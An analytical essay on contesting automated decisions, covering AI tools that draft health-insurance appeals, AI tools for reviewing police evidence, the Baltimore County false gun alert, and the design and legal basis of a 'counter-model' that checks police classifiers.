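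Many American insurers make doctors ask permission before they provide an expensive treatment, a step called prior authorisation. If the insurer refuses, it sends a letter giving a reason, and the patient or doctor can appeal. Some plans allow a further appeal to an outside reviewer.

### From a denial letter to an appeal

Holden Karau, a software engineer in San Francisco, built Fight Health Insurance after years of disputes with her own insurers. She spent about $10,000 and a year of nights and weekends on it. The podcast episode *Fight health insurance* (An Arm and a Leg, 2024) describes how an early version worked.

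1. The patient scans the denial letter, converts it to text and removes their name and address.
2. The patient can add an account of the case and the documents that set out the plan's benefits.
3. A language model writes several draft appeals.
4. The patient chooses among the drafts, edits the result and sends it to the insurer.

Karau's first prototype generated an argument that an insurer should cover a procedure because of the "llama llama virus", which doesn't exist. She improved the model by training it on thousands of decisions from California, where some patients can ask the state for an independent medical review. The state publishes each decision with the diagnosis, the treatment and the reviewer's reasons for finding the treatment necessary or unnecessary.

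Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, offers a similar service for free. Its AI models analyse the denial letter, search the patient's policy and outside medical research, and draft a letter for that patient, according to The Iola Register, a Kansas newspaper.

Claimable, a company that charges $50 an appeal, does more of the work for the patient. In *Revealed*, its chief AI officer, Veigulis, says that patients answer questions and upload their paperwork, which the software compares with medical evidence and the relevant laws. Some models draft the appeal and others check it for errors. The patient then reviews the letter and can mark anything that looks wrong. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Claimable restricts the software to a curated set of studies, laws, past appeals and clinical policies to keep it from making things up.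 This restriction limits the service to 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

Claimable's checking models could miss the drafting models' mistakes if both sets of models have the same weaknesses. Patients may not catch those mistakes in their own review either, since few can tell whether a medical study supports the sentence that cites it. Veigulis acknowledges that patients aren't experts, which is why the company relies on its checking models.

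### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private-insurance version of the federal programme that mainly covers older Americans. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers must send to the government. It found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

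Those odds give patients a good reason to appeal, but they don't show that four-fifths of denials are wrong. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients or doctors appeal about 115. They win 93 and lose 22, and nobody tests the other 885. People may be more likely to appeal when their case is strong, the treatment is expensive, or the doctor has staff to write the letter. From the appeal data alone, the share of all denials that are wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every untested denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

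A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer may also prefer to reverse its own denial before an independent reviewer does. Any appeal that a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects goes automatically to such a reviewer, and a reversal there counts against the plan's public star rating.

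The prospect of outside review may also make insurers check their own denials more carefully. The health department's inspector general gave this as a possible reason why appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage than in two other markets, where no automatic medical review follows. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives success rates for 2025 of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. These figures cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, so the 67% doesn't show a fall from the previous year's 80.7%.

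The inspector general also studied care after a hospital stay. The first three columns of figures below come from KFF's account of that study, and the last is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 |
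| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 |

Appeals overturn nearly the same share of all insurer denials for nursing care as for long-term hospital care. Appeals of nursing care denials succeed far more often, but insurers' nursing care denials are appealed only half as often. The true error rates could still differ a great deal, because most denials in all three rows were never appealed.

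The same distinction is partly at issue in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, relatives of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the program to cut off care too early. Because patients had won more than 90% of appeals, the relatives alleged that the program had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denied that the program made coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge allowed claims of breach of contract and bad faith to proceed, but did not rule on the program's accuracy.

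Appeals over bills for care that patients have already received are quite different. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million denied claims from in-network doctors and hospitals. Patients appealed fewer than 1%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, so a letter citing medical studies would help with few of these disputes. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim.

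### Whether the tools win more appeals

Claimable reported that 80% of appeals in its pilot programme succeeded. Its chief executive, Warris Bokhari, gives 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, while IBTimes UK's *Claimable* puts the rate above 85%. These are the company's own claims, and they show little about how much the tool helps unless we know how often the same patients would have won with an ordinary letter. A rate of 80% is no better than the average for Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024, but it would be more than twice the average for marketplace claims. Claimable also chooses which conditions to cover, and may choose ones where appeals tend to succeed.

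Fight Health Insurance had about 300 users within weeks of its public launch. Karau later heard from some users whose insurers had approved their treatment, but those whose appeals failed may have been less likely to write.

An independent study, *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026), assessed whether letters ChatGPT-5 wrote to request kidney medicines in 29 scenarios were correct and how strong their clinical reasoning was. This is a useful test of a draft, but it doesn't measure what insurers decide. No independent study seems to have established that letters from any of the three appeal tools succeed more often than ordinary letters.

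Researchers could test whether an appeal tool helps more patients get treatment by offering it to a random half of patients who receive a denial. They would then compare the share of each half who eventually get the treatment, including those who never appeal. The success rate of the appeals could be misleading. Suppose a tool doubled appeals from 115 to 230 per 1,000 denials, and 46 of the 115 extra appeals succeeded. The success rate would fall from 81% to 60%, but 46 more patients would get their treatment.

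### What it means to say that AI does not deny care

In July 2026 UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter accepts that this is technically true but says that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so its clients are on the other side of these disputes.

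In her account, the software approves requests that look straightforward and sends the rest to a clinician. The software therefore determines which patients risk a denial, even though clinicians make every denial. Suppose hospitals A and B each submit 500 equally sound requests, and clinicians deny 10% of the requests they review. If the software approves all of A's requests and sends all of B's to clinicians, A's patients will receive no denials and B's will receive 50.

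Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests the software sends to a clinician and those it doesn't. That would help, although the two groups may differ in ways that justify the extra scrutiny. An insurer could test whether they do by giving clinicians an unmarked random sample of requests the software would have approved, mixed in with the rest. If clinicians denied both kinds equally often, the software would not be identifying weaker requests.

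A police force could truthfully say that its classifier doesn't stop or arrest anyone, because officers do. Sutter's reply applies more strongly to policing. A patient whose request goes to a clinician may wait a little longer and still get approval, but when a classifier's output leads an officer to question someone, the questioning itself harms that person, even if the officer takes no further action.

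### Automating both sides

Carmel Shachar, who directs the health law clinic at Harvard Law School, worries that the two sides will simply automate the dispute. In The Iola Register, she calls the prospect of two robots arguing over a patient's care unsatisfying and warns of "an AI-enabled treadmill that just speeds up". Doctors already use AI to add clinical detail to their requests, hoping that insurers' software will approve them automatically. Sutter says that insurers treat the criteria as proprietary and can change them, so doctors must keep guessing what to include.

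Patent filings from subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group describe technology that could write a request for treatment, approve or deny it, automatically appeal a denial and review the appeal. The filings don't show that anyone has built or used this technology. If one company ran all four steps, an error shared by its programs could go uncaught at every step, and the appeal would not be an independent check.

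More appeals could still reduce wrongful denials. An insurer can save money by wrongly denying care if few patients object, and Karau hopes to change that by making denials more expensive. Her plan depends on each appeal costing the insurer money, as it does when a person has to read every letter. If another program can reject well-founded appeals in seconds, the insurer has little reason to make fewer bad denials.

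A counter-model can quickly write a hundred objections to a police classifier's decisions, but a supervisor needs time to read each one. This is another reason to keep its objections few, short and tied to a document.

### Searching police evidence for the defence

Defence lawyers receive far more recorded evidence than they can review. AI tools transcribe body-camera footage, jail calls and interviews, so a lawyer can search for a word and jump to that point in the recording. Some also summarise police reports and witness statements and mark contradictions between them.

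*Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026) collects examples from American defence offices. Kentucky's public defenders use JusticeText on body-camera footage and reported that it saved hours per case and helped them find contradictions in police statements. A Wisconsin defender used it to uncover police misconduct, including cases in which detectives had deliberately destroyed evidence. The California Innocence Project used another tool, CoCounsel, to look for inconsistencies in witnesses' accounts. These examples show that the tools can find important evidence, but users can't easily report contradictions that a tool missed.

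In a paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), Mason Clark, a law professor in Texas, argues that defence lawyers have an ethical duty to use AI. He cites professional rules that require lawyers to be competent and diligent, and an official comment that competence includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. He adds that criminal trials rely on both sides presenting their strongest case. If prosecutors can search a phone's contents in hours and the defence needs weeks, the defence may miss important evidence. NACDL (2026) quoted its president when it announced the paper, saying that defenders have "an ethical duty" to rise to the opportunity.

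The rules Clark cites more clearly support a duty to understand these tools than a duty to use them. A lawyer could study a product, find it unreliable and reasonably refuse it. Clark recognises that many defenders can't afford secure tools, so a strict duty might demand more than they can deliver. He also reports that companies often design products for prosecutors and later sell them to the defence. A defence lawyer who relies on the same product as the prosecution may find it harder to argue that the product is unreliable.

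*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 14 people between March and August 2025. Thirteen were current or former public defenders, and the other was an investigator in a defender's office. They were interested in AI but cautious about it. Twelve were keen to use it on evidence, although about seven in ten had not used it professionally. Several wanted help finding the few relevant minutes in hours of video, and one had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. The sample is small and AI products have changed since, so the study is better evidence of the problems defenders face than of how many now use AI.

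More than half of the participants called the output they had seen unhelpful or unreliable. One described legal research tools that gave a plausible answer and cited a real case, but the case didn't support the answer. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented case, because the case exists and the lawyer has to read it to find the mistake.

Participants said they would check a transcript by finding a keyword and listening to the recording at that point. This catches words the software wrongly inserted but not words it missed. If an officer says "gun" and the transcript has "gone", a search for "gun" won't find that passage. Clark warns that transcription software may make mistakes with accents, technical terms and poor sound. Lawyers could estimate how much a search misses by also listening to a few randomly chosen passages from each recording.

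Confidentiality was the main concern for everyone Cheong and colleagues interviewed. Participants refused to put identifying information about clients into an AI system without their office's approval, and many wanted tools that kept all data in-house. One questioned colleagues' consistency, since they stored files with Google or Dropbox without similar worries. Some prosecutors handed over sensitive evidence, such as bank records, only if the defence agreed not to submit it to AI. Such an agreement rules out even running a transcription program on the evidence. Clark advises defenders to check court orders before uploading evidence and to ask for changes where necessary.

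### What carries over to police classifiers

The appeal tools work because insurance law gives patients written notice of a denial, a stated reason that the tools can answer, and a deadline for objecting. In some plans, an outside reviewer can also overrule the insurer. Many police flags come with no notice, no deadline and no outside reviewer. For example, a person on a list of planned home visits may learn they are on it only when officers arrive.

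A critic can still work without notifying the person if the police force records each flag in a form the critic can use. This record would serve as the denial letter. It should include the score, the threshold, the records behind the flag, the policy that permits action and the action the police plan to take. The force should also set a deadline for the critic's response, which might be two days for a home visit.

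Missing evidence is harder to supply in policing than in health insurance. A patient's doctor holds the medical records and can send the insurer whatever the first request left out. Much of the evidence about a police classifier's flag is in police files, and defense lawyers struggle to examine the software even after a client has been charged. The counter-model would therefore need its own access to court files.

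Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors left almost nine in ten denials uncontested, even with a letter and a clear right to appeal. A counter-model that checks every flag from a police classifier doesn't depend on people objecting, but its success rate can mislead in the same way as the insurers' figures.

Suppose a critic objects to 100 of 600 flags, and supervisors agree that 80 of those 100 are unsupported. Supervisors can't tell from that 80% success rate how many unsupported flags the critic missed, so they should also review a random 100 of the other 500, without knowing whether the critic objected to each flag. If they find 10 unsupported flags in that sample, there are probably about 50 among the 500. The estimated total is then 130 unsupported flags out of 600, or about 22%, of which the critic found 80.

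Karau could train her model because California had published thousands of review decisions with reasons. A police force could do the same with reviews of its flags, removing names and identifying details. Builders could then use those reviews to train critics and to test whether a critic raises the objections that reviewers accept.

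## Who controls the check, what a dissent triggers, and whether accountability improves

A dissent can protect someone only if it reaches the people about to act and they have to respond to it. In October 2025, three officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly rejected an AI system's report of a gun at a school, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later. A counter-model's dissent could also fail to reach the police.

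### The Baltimore County gun alert

Omnilert, a private company, sells software that searches security camera images for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County's school district introduced it in 2023. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff review each alert and notify the police if they confirm it. If they cancel it, nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

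On 20 October, Taki Allen, then 16, was outside Kenwood High School with teammates after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software produced an alert, and the company's staff saw the image first. A spokesperson said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company verified and forwarded it within seconds. The district received the alert at 7.04 pm. Its executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and the police department's safe schools facilitator then reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7.06. They had recognised a bag of crisps, according to the lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

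The principal received the alert as a text message. The Banner's *IG says no bias found* summarises the findings of the state's Inspector General for Education on what happened next. The principal opened the link to the video, enlarged the image and missed the separate message announcing a cancellation, which can happen when someone does this on a phone. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.

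The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found no gun. The lawsuit says they also handcuffed and searched his three friends. The principal noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the school grounds.

Police came because someone who had missed the cancellation restarted the response by phone, outside the alert system. Ten of the fifteen people who had received the alert were in the police department, but the officers at the school still acted on a report of a weapon. The inspector general warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

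In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that the principal had not seen it. The lawsuit also alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these allegations. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* appears to place the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline, the inspector general's findings and the lawsuit place it before the police arrived.

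The inspector general found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software examines moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. But the rate of false alerts can vary with people's skin colour even when race is not an input, and the finding doesn't compare those rates. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

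Reports also differ on how often the software is wrong. The Banner says that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required staff to notify the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the lawsuit, citing the inspector general, puts the share of false positives above 99%. The two figures aren't equivalent, because an alert about a police officer's own gun would be accurate but need no response. Either way, human reviewers stop nearly every alert, so the district's safety depends on whether their decisions stay in effect. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

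The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same format, and training staff twice a year. Even with training, someone could still relay a cancelled alert by telephone. A stronger remedy would attach the cancellation to the image, so that nobody could open or forward it without the cancellation. The police dispatcher could also ask for the alert's number and check its status before sending anyone. A counter-model's dissent needs to be attached to the image and checked by the dispatcher in the same way.

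The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The four students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page, they seek damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

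### What a dissent should trigger

In the political scientist Mark Bovens's model of accountability, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* uses this model to study disputes over AI. By that standard, a counter-model can only call a decision into question. Whether the police must then justify that decision depends on what a dissent triggers.

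| Rule | What happens after a dissent | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Police act as planned, and the dissent goes on record | Gunshot alerts | Nobody may read the log |
| Written reasons | A named supervisor must answer the dissent before police act | Face matches, home visits | Supervisors may reuse a stock answer |
| Delay | Police wait until a review or a deadline | Home visits | Somebody can run out the clock |
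| Block | Police may not act on the flag unless an outside adjudicator overrules the dissent | Searches and arrests that would rest mainly on a flag | The counter-model's mistakes become binding |

In the invented example, 490 of the 610 flags were false. The counter-model contested 343 of the false flags and 24 of the correct ones. If dissents were only logged, police would still make all 490 needless visits. If each dissent blocked a visit and nobody overruled the block, police would make 147 needless visits and fail to act on 24 correct flags.

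Suppose instead that supervisors must answer each dissent with written reasons, and that they accept 70% of the sound dissents and half of the mistaken ones. Police would drop about 240 false flags and 12 correct ones. Answering 367 dissents at 15 minutes each would take supervisors about 92 hours. If they all pasted in the same sentence and acted on the flags anyway, the force would have spent that time and got the same results as under the logging rule. It should therefore publish how often each unit overrules dissents, and have an outsider read a random sample of the answers.

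If a dissent delays action on a flag, there needs to be a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the flag then goes ahead, a force that is reluctant to review it can just wait. If the flag lapses, a shortage of reviewers can stop visits that nobody has assessed. A reasonable compromise would be to send expired cases to a more senior officer, who has to sign for whatever the force decides.

A short delay to a home visit adds little risk. If a person's risk is spread evenly over eighteen months, a two-day wait has about a 1 in 274 chance of covering the day of the shooting. Among the 24 correct flags that the counter-model contested, the chance that at least one shooting fell within the delay would be about 8%. The risk would be higher just after a shooting, when retaliation is more likely, so the force could shorten the wait in those cases.

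If a dissent blocks the classifier's flag, the counter-model decides every case it contests and would then need a check of its own. The block should apply only to the flag. An officer who has a witness's report can still act on that report, but should record it before learning of the dissent. Otherwise the force can search for another reason to act each time the counter-model dissents.

An urgent alert needs a different rule. If a counter-model objects to a gunshot alert, the dispatcher should still send a car but tell the officers that the report is doubtful because of the objection. At Kenwood, the reviewers had already finished their review and agreed that there was no gun. Their cancellation should have blocked any dispatch on that alert, while leaving police free to respond to a new report from someone who had seen a weapon.

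### Who should own the counter-model

No single owner combines independence with quick access to police files.

| Owner | Independence | Access | Cost | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police force | Low | Full, before police act | Lowest, since the data is in place | Keep tools that officers like, avoid scandals |
| Vendor | Low | Full for its own software, partial for police files | Part of the contract price | Keep the contract |
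| Regulator | High, if its budget is secure | As the law allows, usually afterwards | Public money, spread over many forces | Find breaches, avoid fights it can't win |
| Separate public body | High, if police neither fund nor appoint it | Needs a live feed that the law guarantees | Highest | Follows its mandate |
| Defence side | High | Late and partial, usually after a charge | Falls on offices with little money | Help the client |

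A police force could run the check quickly, but it would also control the settings, and could lower the counter-model's threshold u until dissents were too few to be a nuisance. The vendor has a similar conflict of interest, and may also define a good result differently. Omnilert says it sends people anything that could be a firearm, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That policy is sensible for a first alert but poorly suited to a second opinion meant to catch false alarms. In Baltimore County, the company's staff forwarded an image that the district's reviewers rejected within two minutes.

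Regulators are better placed to inspect a year of dissents and suspend a product than to review flags as they come in. They can also struggle to enforce their penalties. *Push and Pushback* reports that several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, the face-matching company, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. A police force can't make that argument to its own country's regulator, but it may have more staff and better lawyers than the regulator does.

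Defence lawyers have the strongest motive to find mistakes, but most join a case after the arrest. A person who gets a warning visit but is not charged has no defence lawyer. A public body could let defence lawyers query its counter-model after their client is charged.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public can contest decisions about AI only if people can organise, different bodies hold different powers, and independent sources provide information. Their subject is private AI companies. Applied to policing, separate powers would mean that the force decides, someone else runs the counter-model, and a third party resolves serious disagreements.

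In a first version, the counter-model could run on police computers so that case files stay where they are. Only a public body would control the settings, and it would receive every dissent as it occurs. A police supervisor could answer routine dissents, and an outside adjudicator could handle disputed arrests and searches. Many small forces could share one public body, since few could afford their own.

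### The law in the European Union

The often-cited Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, express their view and obtain human intervention. But the GDPR does not apply when authorities responsible for preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crime process data for those purposes. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs that processing. The GDPR still covers police processing for other purposes, such as payroll, and it would normally cover a European school that ran gun detection cameras, at least until the police took over.

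Each member state writes the directive's rules into its own law. Under Article 11, states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, the article doesn't mention a right to contest the decision. The directive mentions challenging the decision only in a recital, which helps judges interpret the law but creates no right by itself.

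Article 11 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an officer usually decides whether a flag leads to a stop. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might read the directive the same way for a police force that nearly always acts on a classifier's flags. Records of how often supervisors overrule the classifier would then be useful evidence.

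A person who doesn't know about a flag may have another way to get it checked. The directive allows states to restrict what police disclose, for instance to protect an investigation. When police withhold information under such a restriction, the person can ask the data protection authority to check the processing on their behalf. The authority could use a counter-model for that check, though someone still has to suspect the police enough to ask.

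Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. One ban covers AI that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. It also generally doesn't cover ordinary forecasts of where crime will occur, because they don't make predictions about individuals.

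A counter-model can't make a banned prediction lawful. If it also works from a profile, the prediction still rests solely on profiling, though a police force might argue that the second model's review changes that.

Most police classifiers that the Act permits will face its rules for high-risk systems, but those rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For law enforcement systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the original Act also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

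Article 14, on human oversight, is among the postponed rules. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and disregard or override its output. For remote biometric identification, which includes many police face searches, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats that requirement as disproportionate for police work. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a second opinion. A counter-model could help those two people but not replace either of them.

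Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, although other laws can create exceptions. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right against the police before December 2027.

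The Omnibus makes one part of building a counter-model easier. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that developers and users of AI systems in general may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could. An outside body testing another organisation's classifier would still need its own legal basis.

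### The position in the United States

No federal law gives people a general right to contest a police decision because AI contributed to it, but they can challenge what the police did. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, so a defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence, and someone the police never charged can sue. These cases depend on whether officers had sufficient grounds at the time. A court can find that they did even if the software was wrong, and it will rule months or years after the stop.

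*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces changes in the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. A 2024 memorandum required notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept public inventories, appeal and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out. The memoranda apply only to federal agencies, not to city police.

States fill some of this gap, for example with laws requiring disclosure to defendants when police have used AI. Gaikwad and colleagues studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies in the same document that the instructions create no enforceable right. A resident who receives no notice therefore can't enforce the agency's duty to give it.

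Gaikwad and colleagues ask four questions of any such document: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. A counter-model that only logs its dissents helps with the first two, but it gives nobody a place to complain or the power to correct anything.

Congress has considered an AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent audits for bias and limit harmful uses. In *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response, and an AI Accountability Crisis*, Stewart (2025) supports such rules and argues that the companies that build these systems and the institutions that buy them must be held responsible. For now, the Baltimore County students have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence, false imprisonment and unreasonable search.

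### How institutions respond when people challenge them

*Push and Pushback* is the best evidence on what happens after someone objects to an AI system. Its six researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "lawsuit", "protest" and "petition", and got 296 results. They also drew on news reports and two earlier studies of 40 and 48 cases. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. From these they selected 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, stopping when further cases revealed no new patterns.

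One researcher coded every case, and two others each independently coded half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had missed some evidence, and resolved the differences together. The cases extend well beyond policing, to health benefits, exam grades and chatbots, among other subjects. The researchers identified six kinds of response.

| Response | Example from the collection | What the owner of a police counter-model could prepare |
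|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions | A named person who answers for each step |
| Deny or play down the harm | New York police denied an institutional relationship with Clearview AI, which reporters later contradicted | Logs that the force can't alter |
| Restrict who can challenge | The German state of Hesse defended its police data system, HessenDATA, under state security law | A right to query and appeal, in place before launch |
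| Justify the system | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" for a false accusation after a face match | Tests of how officers use the tool as well as of its accuracy |
| Keep it secret | Idaho called its formula for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret | A contract that permits disclosure |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice | Deadlines with automatic consequences |

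Such responses aren't always dishonest. The researchers acknowledge that blaming a human operator may sometimes be fair, and the Detroit officers may well have investigated badly. But blaming them lets the force keep using the software without asking whether it makes bad investigations more likely.

Five factors affected whether a challenge succeeded: how clearly people could trace the harm, whether they formed coalitions and gained attention, how much the institution stood to lose by changing, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how the challengers framed the problem. Institutions could act quickly when the harm was obvious and an alternative was available. The British government withdrew its exam-grading algorithm in 2020, and the collection includes three other disputes that ended within the year they began.

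The Idaho dispute has gone on for fourteen years. When the state refused to reveal its formula, people who had lost care argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. A court agreed and ordered a replacement in 2017, but Idaho had still not fully implemented it by 2026.

A counter-model would mainly help with the first factor, by producing evidence that connects a harm to a particular flag. *Push and Pushback* concludes that strength in one factor can't make up for a lack of another, so better evidence would do little for someone with no court or regulator able to act on it. The collection can't show how often challenges succeed, because it contains only disputes that became public, which the researchers chose for variety.

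### The case for the check

Elkin-Koren and Perel argue that automated decisions should be contested at the scale at which they are made, and their argument applies strongly to police flags. Baltimore County's software produced thousands of alerts, and individual complaints could not have brought them all under review before anyone acted. The district's reviewers show that a quick check of every alert is possible. A counter-model could extend such checks to systems whose flags now go straight to officers, if its dissents were accurate enough to deserve the officers' attention.

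They also hope that a second system will expose value choices hidden in the first. In policing, the dissent threshold could express such a choice as a single number. If a public body sets u at 0.1, it has decided that missing one future shooting is as bad as nine needless visits. Residents can argue about that ratio at a council meeting, but not if a vendor has chosen the threshold and kept it secret. A published figure may not reflect anyone's considered view, however, and residents would also need to know how many visits it leads to in their own neighbourhood.

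People who work with defendants make the argument about resources, including Mason Clark, who wants defence lawyers to match the prosecution's use of AI. A shared public counter-model would spare each lawyer the cost of hiring an expert to ask the same basic questions. *Push and Pushback* similarly recommends reusable tools, complaint templates and shared records of harm, so that people don't start each dispute from nothing. Defendants could fall behind again if police bought better software for defending flags than the public body could afford for contesting them.

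### The case against it

A counter-model could make people accept a police classifier that the force should withdraw. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a general form of this objection, based on the experience of social media companies. Meta set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts. Abiri thinks such procedures can make the use of power less arbitrary, but can't justify a company holding that power. A fairer process for disputing forecasts would likewise not satisfy the people in Ziosi and Pruss's study who wanted to end predictive policing.

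Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related risk, "legitimacy before protection", in which a government's inventories and plans win public trust before anyone can use them to correct a decision. Researchers could test for this in policing by telling one group of residents about a classifier alone and another group about the same classifier with a counter-model that only logs its dissents. If the second group trusted the classifier more, the counter-model would have reassured people without protecting them.

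The best reply is that people can withdraw a system more easily when they have evidence against it. Abiri himself includes an impartial second look among the conditions for legitimate authority, along with rules from bodies the public recognises and reasons people can understand. An elected council should therefore decide whether police may use the classifier at all before anyone builds a counter-model for it. The council should also set the results that would end the classifier's use. If it will not, the objection is right and the check will mostly protect the classifier.

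Another objection is that more checks leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and *Push and Pushback* finds that institutions take advantage of it. In Baltimore County, each party could point to someone else's part in the failure. Omnilert said its involvement had ended once the alert was marked as resolved, and the superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do. The principal had passed a concern to a police officer, and the officers at the school were responding to a report of a weapon.

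A counter-model would add its operator to that list, and the police could also use the absence of a dissent as an excuse. In the invented example, the counter-model did not contest 147 of the 490 false flags. The police could tell each person affected that two independent systems had supported the visit, although the second had only not contested the flag.

Good records are the strongest answer to this problem. People can reconstruct the Kenwood response almost minute by minute because records show when the alert, the cancellation and the calls occurred. The force should name one officer who answers for each action, whatever the software recommended, and its rules should forbid anyone from citing the absence of a dissent as grounds for a stop. Stewart's demand also has to apply to the counter-model, whose operator should answer for careless testing just as the classifier's vendor does.

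Cohen and Suzor give reasons to worry that exchanges between machines could displace public argument. They accept that companies can learn from consulting the public, but warn that a company that controls the process can restrict who takes part and keep contentious questions off the agenda. People also need to organise, because they gain skills and influence by acting together, and because a minority's strongly felt interest may never win a vote. Two programs that settle thousands of disputes in private give residents no opportunity to organise. The contest between insurers' and patients' software shows how easily each side can respond to automation with more automation.

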